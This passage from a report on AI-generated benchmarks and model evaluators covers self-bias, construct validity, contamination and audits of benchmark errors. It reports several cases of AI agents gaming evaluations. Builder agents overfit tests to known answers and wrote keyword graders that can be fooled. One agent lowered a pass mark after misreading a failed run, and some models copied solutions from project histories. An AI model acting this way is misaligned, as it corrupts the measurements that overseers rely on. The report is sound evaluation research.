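In a separate comparison of 130 models, they found that more capable models made mistakes that were more alike, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues found the same. Errors in the benchmarks' answer keys may explain part of this. If the recorded answer is wrong, capable models will tend to agree on the right one and be counted as sharing a mistake. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, so they don't show whether the trend has continued.

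### Choosing and combining evaluators

Using an evaluator from another family, as Carro and colleagues recommend for judges, prevents a model from examining itself but does less to prevent mistakes that both models share. In the MMLU data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after controlling for accuracy. This agreement was more than five points higher when either model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. An outside evaluator that is as capable as the target may therefore make many of the same mistakes.

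Using several evaluators spreads the advantage around. In the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, every model writes a test, and the program combines them:

1. The models pool their lists of topics, so that no test covers only its author's favourite subjects.
2. They reword one another's questions.
3. Each author sees how the other models answered its questions and reconsiders the key.
4. The program ranks the models on every test and on the combined test. It gives more weight to tests whose results agree with the combined one, recalculates the combined result, and repeats this until the weights settle.

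Across three subjects and two ways of writing questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with scores on human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Token use rose by about 30%.

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from combining the tests. In mathematics, the first three steps lowered it from 0.121 to 0.100, unweighted combination lowered it to 0.022, and adding the weights lowered it to 0.014. Dilution would produce roughly this drop, because if five models each write a fifth of the questions, a model's 0.10 advantage on its own questions adds only 0.02 to its overall result. An average close to zero can also occur when one model's gain cancels out another's loss, so the better correlation with human-made benchmarks is more convincing evidence that the method works.

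Adding evaluators reduced self-bias from 0.030 with three to 0.005 with seven. But evaluators get more weight when they agree with the others, so if six share a mistake and the seventh doesn't, the seventh may get the lowest weight even though its test is the best.

An independent grader removes the largest part of the bias if its errors are unrelated to the models' errors. For the invoice questions, a program that computes the date removes the bias completely. For free text, hiding who wrote each answer takes no extra work. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced bias by 31.5% on average among strongly biased judges, so most of it remained.

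Human-written source material prevents a model from choosing texts that suit it. However, all three models in the translation experiment favoured their own translations of human-written texts when grading, so the test also needs an independent grader. Private documents, such as the developer's own invoices, are better source material than published ones, which the models may have seen in training.

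When a model has to grade, Kim and colleagues recommend measuring its errors against known answers separately for each model it grades. A judge whose scores are two points too high on average may score a closely related model six points too high and a rival model two points too low.

### When the bias matters little

Self-bias is unlikely to change a ranking when the models differ widely in ability. Xu and colleagues had their three evaluators rank three weaker open models on Bemba translation, and all three put Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third. Gemini gave Gemma an average rank of 1.125, between GPT-4.1's 1.110 and Claude's 1.160, even though Gemini and Gemma both come from Google.

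A small measured bias can also mean that the test is saturated. For Chinese to English translation, Claude ranked itself first with 5.63 out of 6 and gave the other two models 5.58 and 5.54. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for bias to show.

A developer who is testing only one model has no ranking to distort. But a model that tests itself may still miss its weaknesses, as the century-year example shows, unless the answer key comes from another source.

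If self-bias adds about six points, as in the mathematics tests, a model that leads its rival by 20 points on a test it wrote is probably better. A three-point lead could be due to self-bias alone, so the comparison should be repeated with a test from another source.

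## Whether a generated test measures what it claims

A test can have a correct answer key and a fair grader and still measure the wrong ability. Suppose a law firm asks an evaluator model for a test of legal reasoning, and the evaluator writes 200 questions like this one: "A tenant may keep a pet if the landlord agrees in writing, unless the pet weighs more than 20 kg. Ms Ortiz's landlord agrees in writing to her 25 kg dog. May she keep it?"

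The correct answer is no, and a target model only has to read to the end of the first sentence to find it. The test mostly measures careful reading. None of its questions covers whether a text message counts as writing, or which of two conflicting court rulings fits a new case, although lawyers spend much of their time on such problems.

The firm gives the test to one target twice, and the target scores 82% and 81%. The evaluator then writes 200 new questions of the same kind, and the target scores 83%. So the test is highly reliable, because repeating it gives nearly the same result.

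The test has low construct validity because it doesn't measure the ability it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about what is being measured. On this definition, validity depends on the claim as well as the questions. A score of 82% is decent evidence that the target can apply a stated rule with an exception, so the firm could make the test far more valid by renaming it.

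Predictive validity is how well a score predicts results outside the test. The firm might compare several models' scores with the marks its lawyers give the models' advice. The test would probably predict how often a model finds the right clause in a lease. If the models range from very weak to very strong, it might even predict the quality of advice on disputed cases, because the strong ones are better at both reading and law. Good predictions therefore don't prove that a test measures the ability named in its title.

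### What benchmark makers report

Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, even counting those that simply argued that their design captured what users want. About 35% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, 31% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

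Most of the papers (78%) defined the ability they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Legal reasoning", for example, would have a contested definition. An evaluator model given only those two words has to choose a definition, and it may choose whichever is easiest to turn into questions.

The remedies for wrong answer keys can steer a generated test away from the hardest part of the ability, because they all favour questions with one answer that a program or document can confirm. The pet question has such an answer, but a question about conflicting rulings may not. Bean and colleagues give a similar example from human exams. AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that people can handle on paper. A good score therefore doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

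Bean and colleagues also recommend measuring any other skills that a test requires. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, requires reading comprehension as well as reasoning, and they suggest finding out how much each contributes. For the legal test, the evaluator could ask plain reading questions about the same passages, such as "What is the weight limit for pets?" If the target misses these too, many of its "legal" errors are probably reading errors.

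### Able according to which evaluator

Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, argue that a claim of ability means little unless it specifies the evaluator. They borrow the idea from the theory of random numbers. A coin toss that is random enough for a person watching with the naked eye isn't random to someone who can use sensors and a fast computer to work out how the coin will land.

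In their framework, an ability is a range of questions together with the acceptable answers to each. An evaluator puts questions to a candidate, choosing later ones in light of earlier answers if it wishes, and then accepts or rejects the candidate as having the ability. The evaluator's power to tell a model from the real thing is

distinction = |P(accepts the model) − P(accepts the true ability)|

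If this is no more than a chosen tolerance, such as 0.05, the evaluator can't distinguish the two.

Suppose one evaluator asks 20 questions like the one about the dog and accepts any candidate that gets at least 13 right. An expert lawyer would almost always pass, and a target that averages 82% would pass about 98% of the time, so the distinction is about 0.02. A second evaluator asks about conflicting rulings and accepts the lawyer 90% of the time and the target 20%, so its distinction is 0.70. The first evaluator would conclude that the target has the ability, and the second would conclude that it doesn't.

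Murty and colleagues conclude that developers who put more resources into a model should also put more into its evaluator, including more examples of the ability and more computing power. They also rule out an evaluator derived directly from the model it examines, because such an evaluator may accept the model's mistakes. An evaluator with the same design as the model could still be fair if it learned the ability from separate examples.

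The framework shows that the claim "this model can reason about law" is incomplete unless it specifies which questions and answers make up legal reasoning, but someone still has to choose them. Murty and colleagues leave the mathematical comparison of evaluator and model resources to future work, and they warn that the definition can't replace a case-by-case assessment before a model goes into use.

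### Agreement with a trusted test

If a trusted test already exists, researchers can check whether the generated test ranks models in the same order. The agents in *EvalBuilder* had to build a cheap substitute for one of two expensive programming benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that involve fixing real software problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks.

Each agent had 16 hours. It could see how seven models had scored on the expensive benchmark, read records of their attempts and try its draft questions on those models. It had no access to three other models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6). After the agent finished, a program gave the final questions to all ten models and graded the new answers with the agent's grading code.

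The main measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of models that the new test puts in the same order as the trusted benchmark. Suppose the trusted benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and the new test ranks them A, C, B, D. Of the six pairs, only B and C are in a different order, so pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. A random order gets 50% on average. Pairs that tie on the trusted benchmark don't count, and ties on the new test count as errors.

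The table gives pairwise accuracy for all pairs and for pairs with at least one of the three withheld models:

| Builder | Terminal-Bench, all | Terminal-Bench, withheld | SWE-bench, all | SWE-bench, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.9% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 41.7% | 61.9% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.2% | 58.3% | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 48.9% | 58.3% | 57.1% | 59.1% |
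| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.4% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 31.8% |

Five of the ten tests did worse than a coin toss overall. The best result, 68.9%, is only about one and a half standard deviations above chance, since random orders of ten models have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. It is also the best of ten single runs, which makes a score that high more likely to occur by chance. Claude's test scored 68.2% on SWE-bench, but it gave the three withheld models identical scores, so it got none of the three pairs among them right.

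*EvalBuilder* suggests that builders with stronger coding and research skills make better tests. But each builder had only one run per benchmark, so this pattern is hard to distinguish from chance. Some builders were also among the ten models being ranked, so their tests could be biased in their own favor.

The records of how the agents worked are more informative than the scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found nine tasks on which the seven visible models happened to score in the right order. To reach the required number of tasks, it added 31 on which they all scored the same. This version had a pairwise accuracy of 90% on the saved answers. When the same seven models retook the final version, accuracy fell to 55%. The agent had mostly fitted its test to one set of answers, so the test wasn't even reliable.

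GPT-5.4 wrote a grader that looked for keywords and signs of code. The researchers tested it with answers made of the expected keywords, a function that did nothing and irrelevant padding, and these answers got high scores. In GPT-5.4's Terminal-Bench version, the grading code handled only some of the tasks. One task it didn't handle asked for a program to merge overlapping intervals, and every non-blank answer scored 0.1.

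DeepSeek-V4-Pro's test for Terminal-Bench raises a harder problem. Ordinary coding tasks were too easy to separate the models, so the agent tried stranger ones, such as writing programs that print their own code or programs without vowels. Accuracy on the visible models rose from 38% to 90% during construction but fell to 67% on fresh answers. Even if it had stayed at 90%, few people would accept that writing code without vowels measures skill at the command line. The agent chose the tasks because they reproduced a ranking, and tasks can do that for many reasons other than measuring the same skill.

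### The circularity objection

Agreement with an old test can't show that a new test measures a new ability. A new test that agrees closely with the old one may measure only what the old one did, while one that disagrees may measure something new or may be bad. *AutoBencher*, described earlier, counts an unexpected ranking of models as a merit because it is novel, while *EvalBuilder* counts it as an error. The old test may also be invalid, in which case agreement with it is a bad sign.

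The objection is weak against *EvalBuilder* itself, because a cheap substitute is supposed to give the same results as the original. But it is a serious one when someone uses the same evidence to argue that a new test measures legal reasoning.

Checking that a test measures what it claims matters more for language models than for people, because most tests rank models in roughly the same order. *Benchmark correlations*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A new legal test could therefore have a correlation of about 0.7 with a trusted legal benchmark without measuring anything specific to law.

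Part of the reason is that the benchmarks cover models from several years, and a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything. Epoch AI points this out and adds that many of its correlations are based on few models. Its related analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, finds one large component common to all the scores and a second that is barely distinguishable from noise.

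Defenders of such comparisons can reply that a new test can be checked against several old ones. It should agree with tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The legal test would pass if it ranked models much as other legal tests do and less as reading tests do. If it agreed best with the reading tests, the firm would have evidence that it measures reading more than legal ability.

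Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, grouped 56 benchmarks by the ability or behaviour each was supposed to measure, then compared how 53 models ranked within and between groups. For each pair of benchmarks, they also hid a fifth of the models' results on individual questions and predicted them, once with a single ability score per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate score for each benchmark. If separate scores predict no better, the two benchmarks may well measure the same thing.

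The approach found at least one benchmark that resembles the legal test. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. This matters because companies often publish BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

For tests of ability, the reply only partly succeeds. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks for the same ability. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, mattered more than a shared subject. If established benchmarks don't separate one ability from another, they can't do much to show which one a new test measures. Desai and colleagues treat an odd result as a reason to look more closely at a benchmark, not as proof that it is invalid.

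Accounting for the models' overall strength would also strengthen the comparison. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that the main "ability" researchers extract when they apply methods from human intelligence testing to language models is largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns instead assumes that size affects several abilities, which produce the scores with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this method predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a method that ignored measurement error. The law firm could more simply compare only models of similar overall strength. If the new test still ranked them as the legal benchmarks did, general strength would be a less likely explanation for the agreement.

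The firm can also check predictive validity, which doesn't require old tests. Its lawyers could mark real advice from each model without seeing the test scores, and the firm could then compare the marks with the scores. This costs more than comparing leaderboards, but the lawyers' marks are much closer to what the firm wants to know.

### Checking that stronger models win

When no trusted test exists, a new one should at least give a clearly stronger model a higher score than a weaker one. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) used this idea at Meta to build five tests for coding agents. Each test covered the work of a different group of developers.

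The tasks come from changes that Meta's programmers made to its private code. The agent being tested receives the title and summary of a change, along with the code as it stood before, and has to write the change itself. GPT-5.5 compares the result with the programmers' version and scores it from 0 to 100, and the agent passes if the score reaches the test's pass mark.

An agent builds each test by writing a search query that selects suitable changes. It tries the tasks on models whose order seems clear from their release dates and public results. For four of the five tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was at the top, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 shared the middle, and Opus 4.5 was at the bottom. The test has to meet two conditions:

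- Every model must beat every model on a lower level by at least 5 percentage points.
- Every pass rate must be between 10% and 85%.

If a test doesn't meet the requirements, the agent repairs it and a person reviews the result. The agent has to try a better search query first and may change the pass mark only as a last resort. It can't change the grader or the expected order without outside evidence to support the change. In one case, Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%. The agent then revised its query to select larger changes, which affected at least three files and 50 lines, and the rates fell to 67% and 59%.

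This procedure keeps adjusting a test until four particular models line up, so the fact that they line up proves little. Shahidi and colleagues therefore froze the tests, drew new tasks and made two comparisons that had played no part in the construction. The new tasks came from all five groups of developers:

| Comparison | Pass rates | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | 65.8% and 60.5% | 5.3 points (1.6 to 8.9) |
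| Opus 4.7 at high and low effort | 60.6% and 54.4% | 6.2 points (2.2 to 10.2) |

Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. The higher setting scored better for all five groups, and GPT-5.5 scored better than the other GPT model for four. The effort result is stronger evidence because GPT-5.5 was also the grader and might have favoured its own work. GPT-5.5 also finished more often, which explains some of its lead. On tasks where both GPT models produced a change, the difference was 3.9 points.

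These results show that the tests respond to differences between models they weren't built around, but not which ability explains those differences. A model that is newer or run at a higher effort setting should also score higher on a test of careful reading, or on almost any other sound test.

### Deliberately broken graders

Shahidi and colleagues also checked whether their two conditions would reject a bad test. They took one group's tasks, ran four models on 52 of them, and graded the same work with the real grader and with five broken versions. With four models on three levels, there are five pairs to put in order, and the researchers ordered them here by average score:

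| Grader | Pass rates | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Real grader | 64–73% | 5 of 5 |
| Compares each answer with the solution to a different task | 0% | 0 of 5 |
| Reads only the agent's account of its work | 90–96% | 5 of 5 |
| Sees the task and the code but no solution | 90–100% | 5 of 5 |
| Scores length alone | 54–65% | 3 of 5 |
| Real grader with a pass mark of 10 out of 100 | 98–100% | 5 of 5 |

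All five broken versions of the grader failed the conditions. The real grader also failed, because two of its five gaps were smaller than 5 points. With 52 tasks, a few results can determine a gap that small. The researchers had expected this problem and set a looser rule before regrading the work. The real grader passed it, and the broken versions still failed.

The third row is the most worrying. A grader that was given no code ranked the models correctly, presumably because better agents also write more convincing reports. It failed only because it passed nearly everything, and a pass mark of 94 would have fixed that. The resulting test would have met both conditions while measuring how well an agent describes its work. Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on human review and the limits on changing the pass mark to prevent it.

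In an early test, Opus 4.5 scored 0% because someone had entered an invalid name for the model, so it never ran. The building agent treated the score as a sign of low ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60. The test was accepted, but the researchers later withdrew it.

Passing by chance is a smaller danger. Shahidi and colleagues shuffled the labels on real results so that no model was truly better than another, then checked whether random selections of tasks met their conditions. At most 0.22% passed on a single attempt, and at most 1.4% within five attempts. This simulation doesn't cover an agent that learns from each failed attempt, so the comparisons with new models were necessary.

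### What the experts found

Three Meta engineers reviewed 30 randomly chosen tasks, each attempted by two models. They rated 15 of the tasks good, nine acceptable and six poor. Of the 58 grades they could check, they considered 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong.

In all five wrong cases, the grader failed an answer for lacking details that the task never mentioned, such as particular values in the programmers' version. These tasks partly measure whether an agent can guess what a programmer at Meta happened to choose. Comparing strong models with weak ones won't reveal the fault if it lowers every model's score equally.

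The true error rate could be higher. Only one engineer looked at each task, and the engineers saw the grader's reasoning before judging its verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

Shahidi and colleagues measured reliability on two further tests built in the same way. Up to one verdict in six changed when they repeated an identical run. These changes mostly cancelled out over a whole test, and repetition explained almost none of the variation in scores. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader raised scores by about 11.5 points but left the agents in the same order. On these tests, the ranking is much more reliable than any single verdict, and a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model graded the answers.

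Shahidi and colleagues call their conditions "necessary, not sufficient" for a valid test, but the conditions are necessary only if the expected order of models is right. If a small model trained on court rulings reasons about law better than a large general one, a valid legal test would rank the small model first. A builder working from the opposite expected order would keep changing that test until the large model won. Shahidi and colleagues reduce this risk by not requiring any order between similar models. When Sonnet 4.6 kept matching Opus 4.6 under several graders, they changed the expected order rather than the test.

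### Damaging a test on purpose

Another approach is to judge the questions directly, without looking at how models rank, but it is hard to know whether those judgments are any good. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) checked their quality scores by deliberately spoiling some tests to see whether the scores would fall.

They worked at IBM on tests for customer-service agents. Each task describes what a customer wants and how the agent should respond under the company's policy. For example, a customer might ask to add a passenger to an existing booking when the policy forbids it. A judge model then measures four things:

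1. whether the expected response fits the customer's request, from 1 to 10
2. whether the expected response follows the policy, from 1 to 10
3. how many policy rules the customer's requests break, on average per task
4. what share of the policy's rules at least three tasks challenge in this way

Koren and colleagues used five models, from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.4, to write tests for an airline and a shop, 975 tasks in all. They then damaged the tests in two ways. One was to swap the expected responses between tasks, so that a customer who wanted a refund might get the response meant for someone changing a name. The first score fell steadily as they did this to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the tasks. The second was to judge airline tasks by the shop's policy and shop tasks by the airline's, and the other three scores fell substantially.

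They also expected tests by stronger models to score higher than tests by weaker ones. They sorted the five writers into three levels, which gives eight pairs of writers from different levels. For the airline, all four scores put every pair in the expected order with each of the three judges. For the shop, an average of 92% of the pairs were in order. This is weaker evidence than the damage experiments, because nobody knows whether the stronger models' tests were better, and judges may just prefer the more detailed writing of a strong model.

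To check the judges' scores, one person rated 50 tasks. The ratings correlated with the judges' scores at between 0.32 and 0.67. If there were no ties, that would mean the person and the judge put about 66% to 84% of pairs of tasks in the same order. Agreement was best on counting broken rules and weaker on the two scores from 1 to 10. The rater was one of the three researchers, although Koren and colleagues call the human ratings independent. With only one rater, the check can't measure how much people would disagree with one another.

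Two judges gave the airline part of τ³-bench, a test written by people, average scores of 3.5 and 4.5 out of 10 for how well the responses fitted the requests, about the same as for tests by the two smallest Llama models. Koren and colleagues explain that τ³-bench usually records only the correct outcome, such as whether to approve a cancellation, while the generated tests spell out every step. Their judge marks down missing steps even when the outcome is right. The quality scores therefore partly measure how detailed an answer key is, which weakens their own construct validity.

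Counting broken rules has a similar weakness. The best generated tests contained 1.5 to 2.3 violations per task, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 in τ³-bench. More violations make a test harder for an agent, but they may also make it less realistic, because many airline customers ask for things the policy allows.

The errors introduced into the tests were also very obvious. A judge that detects a refund request answered with a name change may miss a baggage fee that is $10 too high. A more demanding experiment would introduce small errors of the kind evaluator models make and report how many the judge detects.

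### How the legal test would fare

The law firm's test would probably pass all three kinds of check. Its scores would agree fairly well with those on an established legal benchmark, because models that read carefully tend to be strong in general. The firm could also compare the test with reading benchmarks, and closer agreement there would be a useful warning. But the agreement might not be closer, since scores on tests of different abilities agree so much anyway.

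Newer models would beat older ones on the test, and the target's score of 82% would fall within Meta's range of 10% to 85%. If a stronger model scored too high, the evaluator could make the test harder by adding longer sentences and more exceptions, without adding any law.

The quality scores would also be high, because every answer follows from the rule in its question and a judge would find no contradictions. If someone swapped the answers between questions, the judge would easily detect the errors, but this would show only that it can recognise a wrong answer key.

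The evaluator could expose the problem by taking the law out of each question and keeping everything else. For example, the pet rule could become a board game rule: "A player may keep a card if the dealer agrees, unless the card is worth more than 20 points." If the firm gave both versions to several models and each scored almost the same on the two, the questions would require nothing specific to law. If the scores fell sharply without the legal setting, the models would be drawing on something they had learned about law, though the firm would still have to find out whether it was reasoning or remembered facts.

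The evaluator could also keep the legal problem but make the text easy to read, by stating two conflicting rulings in short, plain sentences and asking which applies to a new case. Lawyers would supply the answers. If the target that scored 82% on the original test gets only 45% of these questions right, but answers simple questions about the same sentences almost perfectly, poor reading can't explain its errors. These questions take more work to prepare because the lawyers have to agree on the answers first. Where they can't agree, the firm has to mark the target's arguments instead of its conclusion.

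## Generated tests compared with fixed benchmarks

The law firm could keep its lawyers' questions as a fixed benchmark or have an evaluator model write new questions for every model the firm considers. The choice affects how easily the questions leak, how comparable scores are between models, how many errors the test contains, how much it costs and how soon it becomes too easy.

### Contamination

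Some of the clearest evidence that models memorise a fixed benchmark concerns SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, adapting its approach to their replies. Only GPT-5 had the official solution. One judge model rated how much detail about the task each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the details away in the strongest cases. All three target models could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks, and in one case Gemini did so when given only the task's ID.

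OpenAI doesn't say how far memorization raised the scores, but it reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. One of them had hidden tests for a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly when it was added to the software. If memorization explains all 31 successes, those tasks alone added about six points to the model's overall score.

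Keeping questions private should help. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs and OpenAI paid for. OpenAI has many of the problems and solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the rest, so scores on the two groups can be compared. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, the hardest, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. This result is reassuring, but the comparison is not very sensitive. Epoch AI had withheld the solutions to only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, so a gap of up to about 15 points could easily arise by chance.

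A target can't have memorised the wording of a question that an evaluator has just written, but the two models have usually trained on much of the same public text, so an evaluator that can recite SWE-bench tasks might produce a close copy of one when asked for a new coding task. The target may also already know the answer to a new question. That is fine in a test of knowledge, but a test of reasoning should require the target to work the answer out. The earlier experiments suggest that follow-up questions about related facts may be safer than rewritten questions.

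Once published, a generated test set can enter training data like any other. New questions also don't help if models can find the answers in the test environment. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a harder set of coding tasks meant to resist contamination. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, later dropped it because some models had copied solutions from the projects' edit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

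A fixed benchmark can avoid memorised answers by using questions that nobody has answered yet. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures from a list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. By 29 October, mathematicians or models had solved 17 of them. Epoch AI notes that no model it had tested by then had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, which was before any of the 17 were solved. Models with later cutoffs may have been trained on those solutions.

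### Comparability

Models' scores are comparable only if the models answer the same questions under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, using special software that rival developers couldn't use. With the benchmark's neutral software it scored 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Adaptive evaluations have this problem too, and they also give each model different questions. The simplest remedy is to freeze the test. The evaluator writes the questions once, and the researchers save them with the answer key and grading code, then give every model the same set. The test is then a model-written fixed benchmark, which can leak and saturate like any other. As explained earlier, the questions also shouldn't come from the failures of any one ranked model.

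If each model needs its own questions, the researchers can add some linking questions that every model answers. Here is an invented example:

| | Linking questions | Model's own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 60% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% |

Models A and B scored the same on their own questions, but B scored 10 points higher on the shared ones, so B's own questions were probably about 10 points harder than A's. Item response theory makes the same adjustment more precisely.

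The adjustment is only as accurate as the comparison on the linking questions. With 20 linking questions, a 10-point lead is two questions, and the standard error of the difference is roughly 14 points, compared with about 4 points for 200 questions. Linking questions can also leak, because they have to stay the same from one test to the next. If B had memorised them, it would look stronger than it is, and its own questions would look harder than they are.

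Benchmarks also change when their makers fix mistakes, and version numbers keep readers from comparing scores on different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists how many problems the June 2026 update corrected and removed, and links to the old version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier fix for a grader fault that had affected one problem. Epoch AI had kept the models' answers, so it could grade them again without rerunning the models.

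Epoch AI recalculated the scores of some earlier models for FrontierMath v2. The scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements. Without the recalculated scores, a reader could have mistaken increases caused by the corrections for progress in the models.

A generated test needs a fuller record than a fixed benchmark, including the evaluator model's exact version, its instructions and any source documents. Even with this record, nobody can repeat the process if the developer withdraws that model, so saving the questions too is safer.

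### Errors in human-made benchmarks

Recent audits have found many errors in benchmarks that experts wrote or approved, but the error rates describe very different samples:

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined closely | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 didn't solve them consistently | Serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 |
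| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, flagged by an automatic filter | 200 or 249 broken tasks, depending on the method |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems, with help from AI | Errors in 42% of the 350 |
| ScienceAgentBench | All 102 tasks, examined by models | 12 defects that the benchmark's makers confirmed |

The 59.4% of audited SWE-bench Verified tasks found to be faulty comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. The most common fault was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. Three experts had reviewed every task when OpenAI put the benchmark together in 2024.

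A model that solved every sound task and failed the 82 unsound ones would score 83.6%. The best published score rose slowly in the six months before the audit, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so the test rather than the models may have caused part of the slowdown.

In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, two groups reviewed the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that a filter had flagged. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4% of the whole benchmark to be broken, while software engineers put the share at 34.1%. OpenAI estimates the share at about 30%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both groups' figures could be too low.

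Broken tasks don't always lower scores. The best model passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro and failed 19.7%. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, the model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Some tests were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the task description left out.

The FrontierMath figure is the easiest to interpret because it covers the whole benchmark. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version followed a month later, with 135 problems repaired and 12 removed. The first estimate was much lower. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

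The benchmark had grown between the two reviews, and they may not have counted the same things as errors. Still, the human reviewers in 2024 probably missed many errors. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and checking the answer independently may take nearly as long. By 2026, models could solve many of the problems, and when a strong model's answers repeatedly differ from the answer key, reviewers have a good reason to check again.

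### Models as auditors

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had models look for such errors directly. Their program, BenchGuard, has a model check a task's instructions, official solution, grading code and software settings for contradictions. They built it for tasks in which an agent runs code, where each part can look fine on its own. In one ScienceAgentBench task, the instructions named one data file but the official solution used a different one. In a second task, the target had to list drugs by chemical formula, but the grading code looked for their names.

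Nine subject experts helped review ScienceAgentBench before its release, but the program still found 12 defects that the benchmark's makers later confirmed. Models can therefore find real errors that experts overlook, but we can't tell what share of the errors they find because nobody knows how many remain.

A second, more informative experiment used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, that independent experts had rechecked. The experts had revised 17 of the tasks to fix what Tu and colleagues count as 24 separate issues. Five models together identified 20 of these issues, compared with 13 for the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6. All five also found an issue the experts had not flagged, in which one official solution silently dropped two samples.

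The models produced 383 findings, including many duplicates and many that matched none of the experts' revisions. Tu and colleagues sorted 272 unmatched findings in under an hour, or about 13 seconds each. That is enough time to discard obvious false alarms but not to check a difficult finding, and the researchers say experts still have to make the final decision.

These audits do not show that generated tests contain fewer errors than human-made ones. *AutoBencher*'s error rate was about 5%, compared with 42% for FrontierMath, but most of *AutoBencher*'s checkers only had to decide whether an article supported an answer, while FrontierMath's reviewers had to check research mathematics. A fair comparison would give the same experts a random mixture of generated and human-written questions of similar difficulty, without telling them which were which.

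One clear advantage of fixed benchmarks is that corrections last. Epoch AI's 135 repairs make every later FrontierMath score more accurate. An evaluator that writes a new test for every model makes new mistakes each time, and someone has to find them.

### Cost

Expert-written questions can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each, so 50 at $1,000 each would cost $50,000. Brown and colleagues generated about 50 using a million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. At an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, those tokens would cost $3.15, or about six cents a question.

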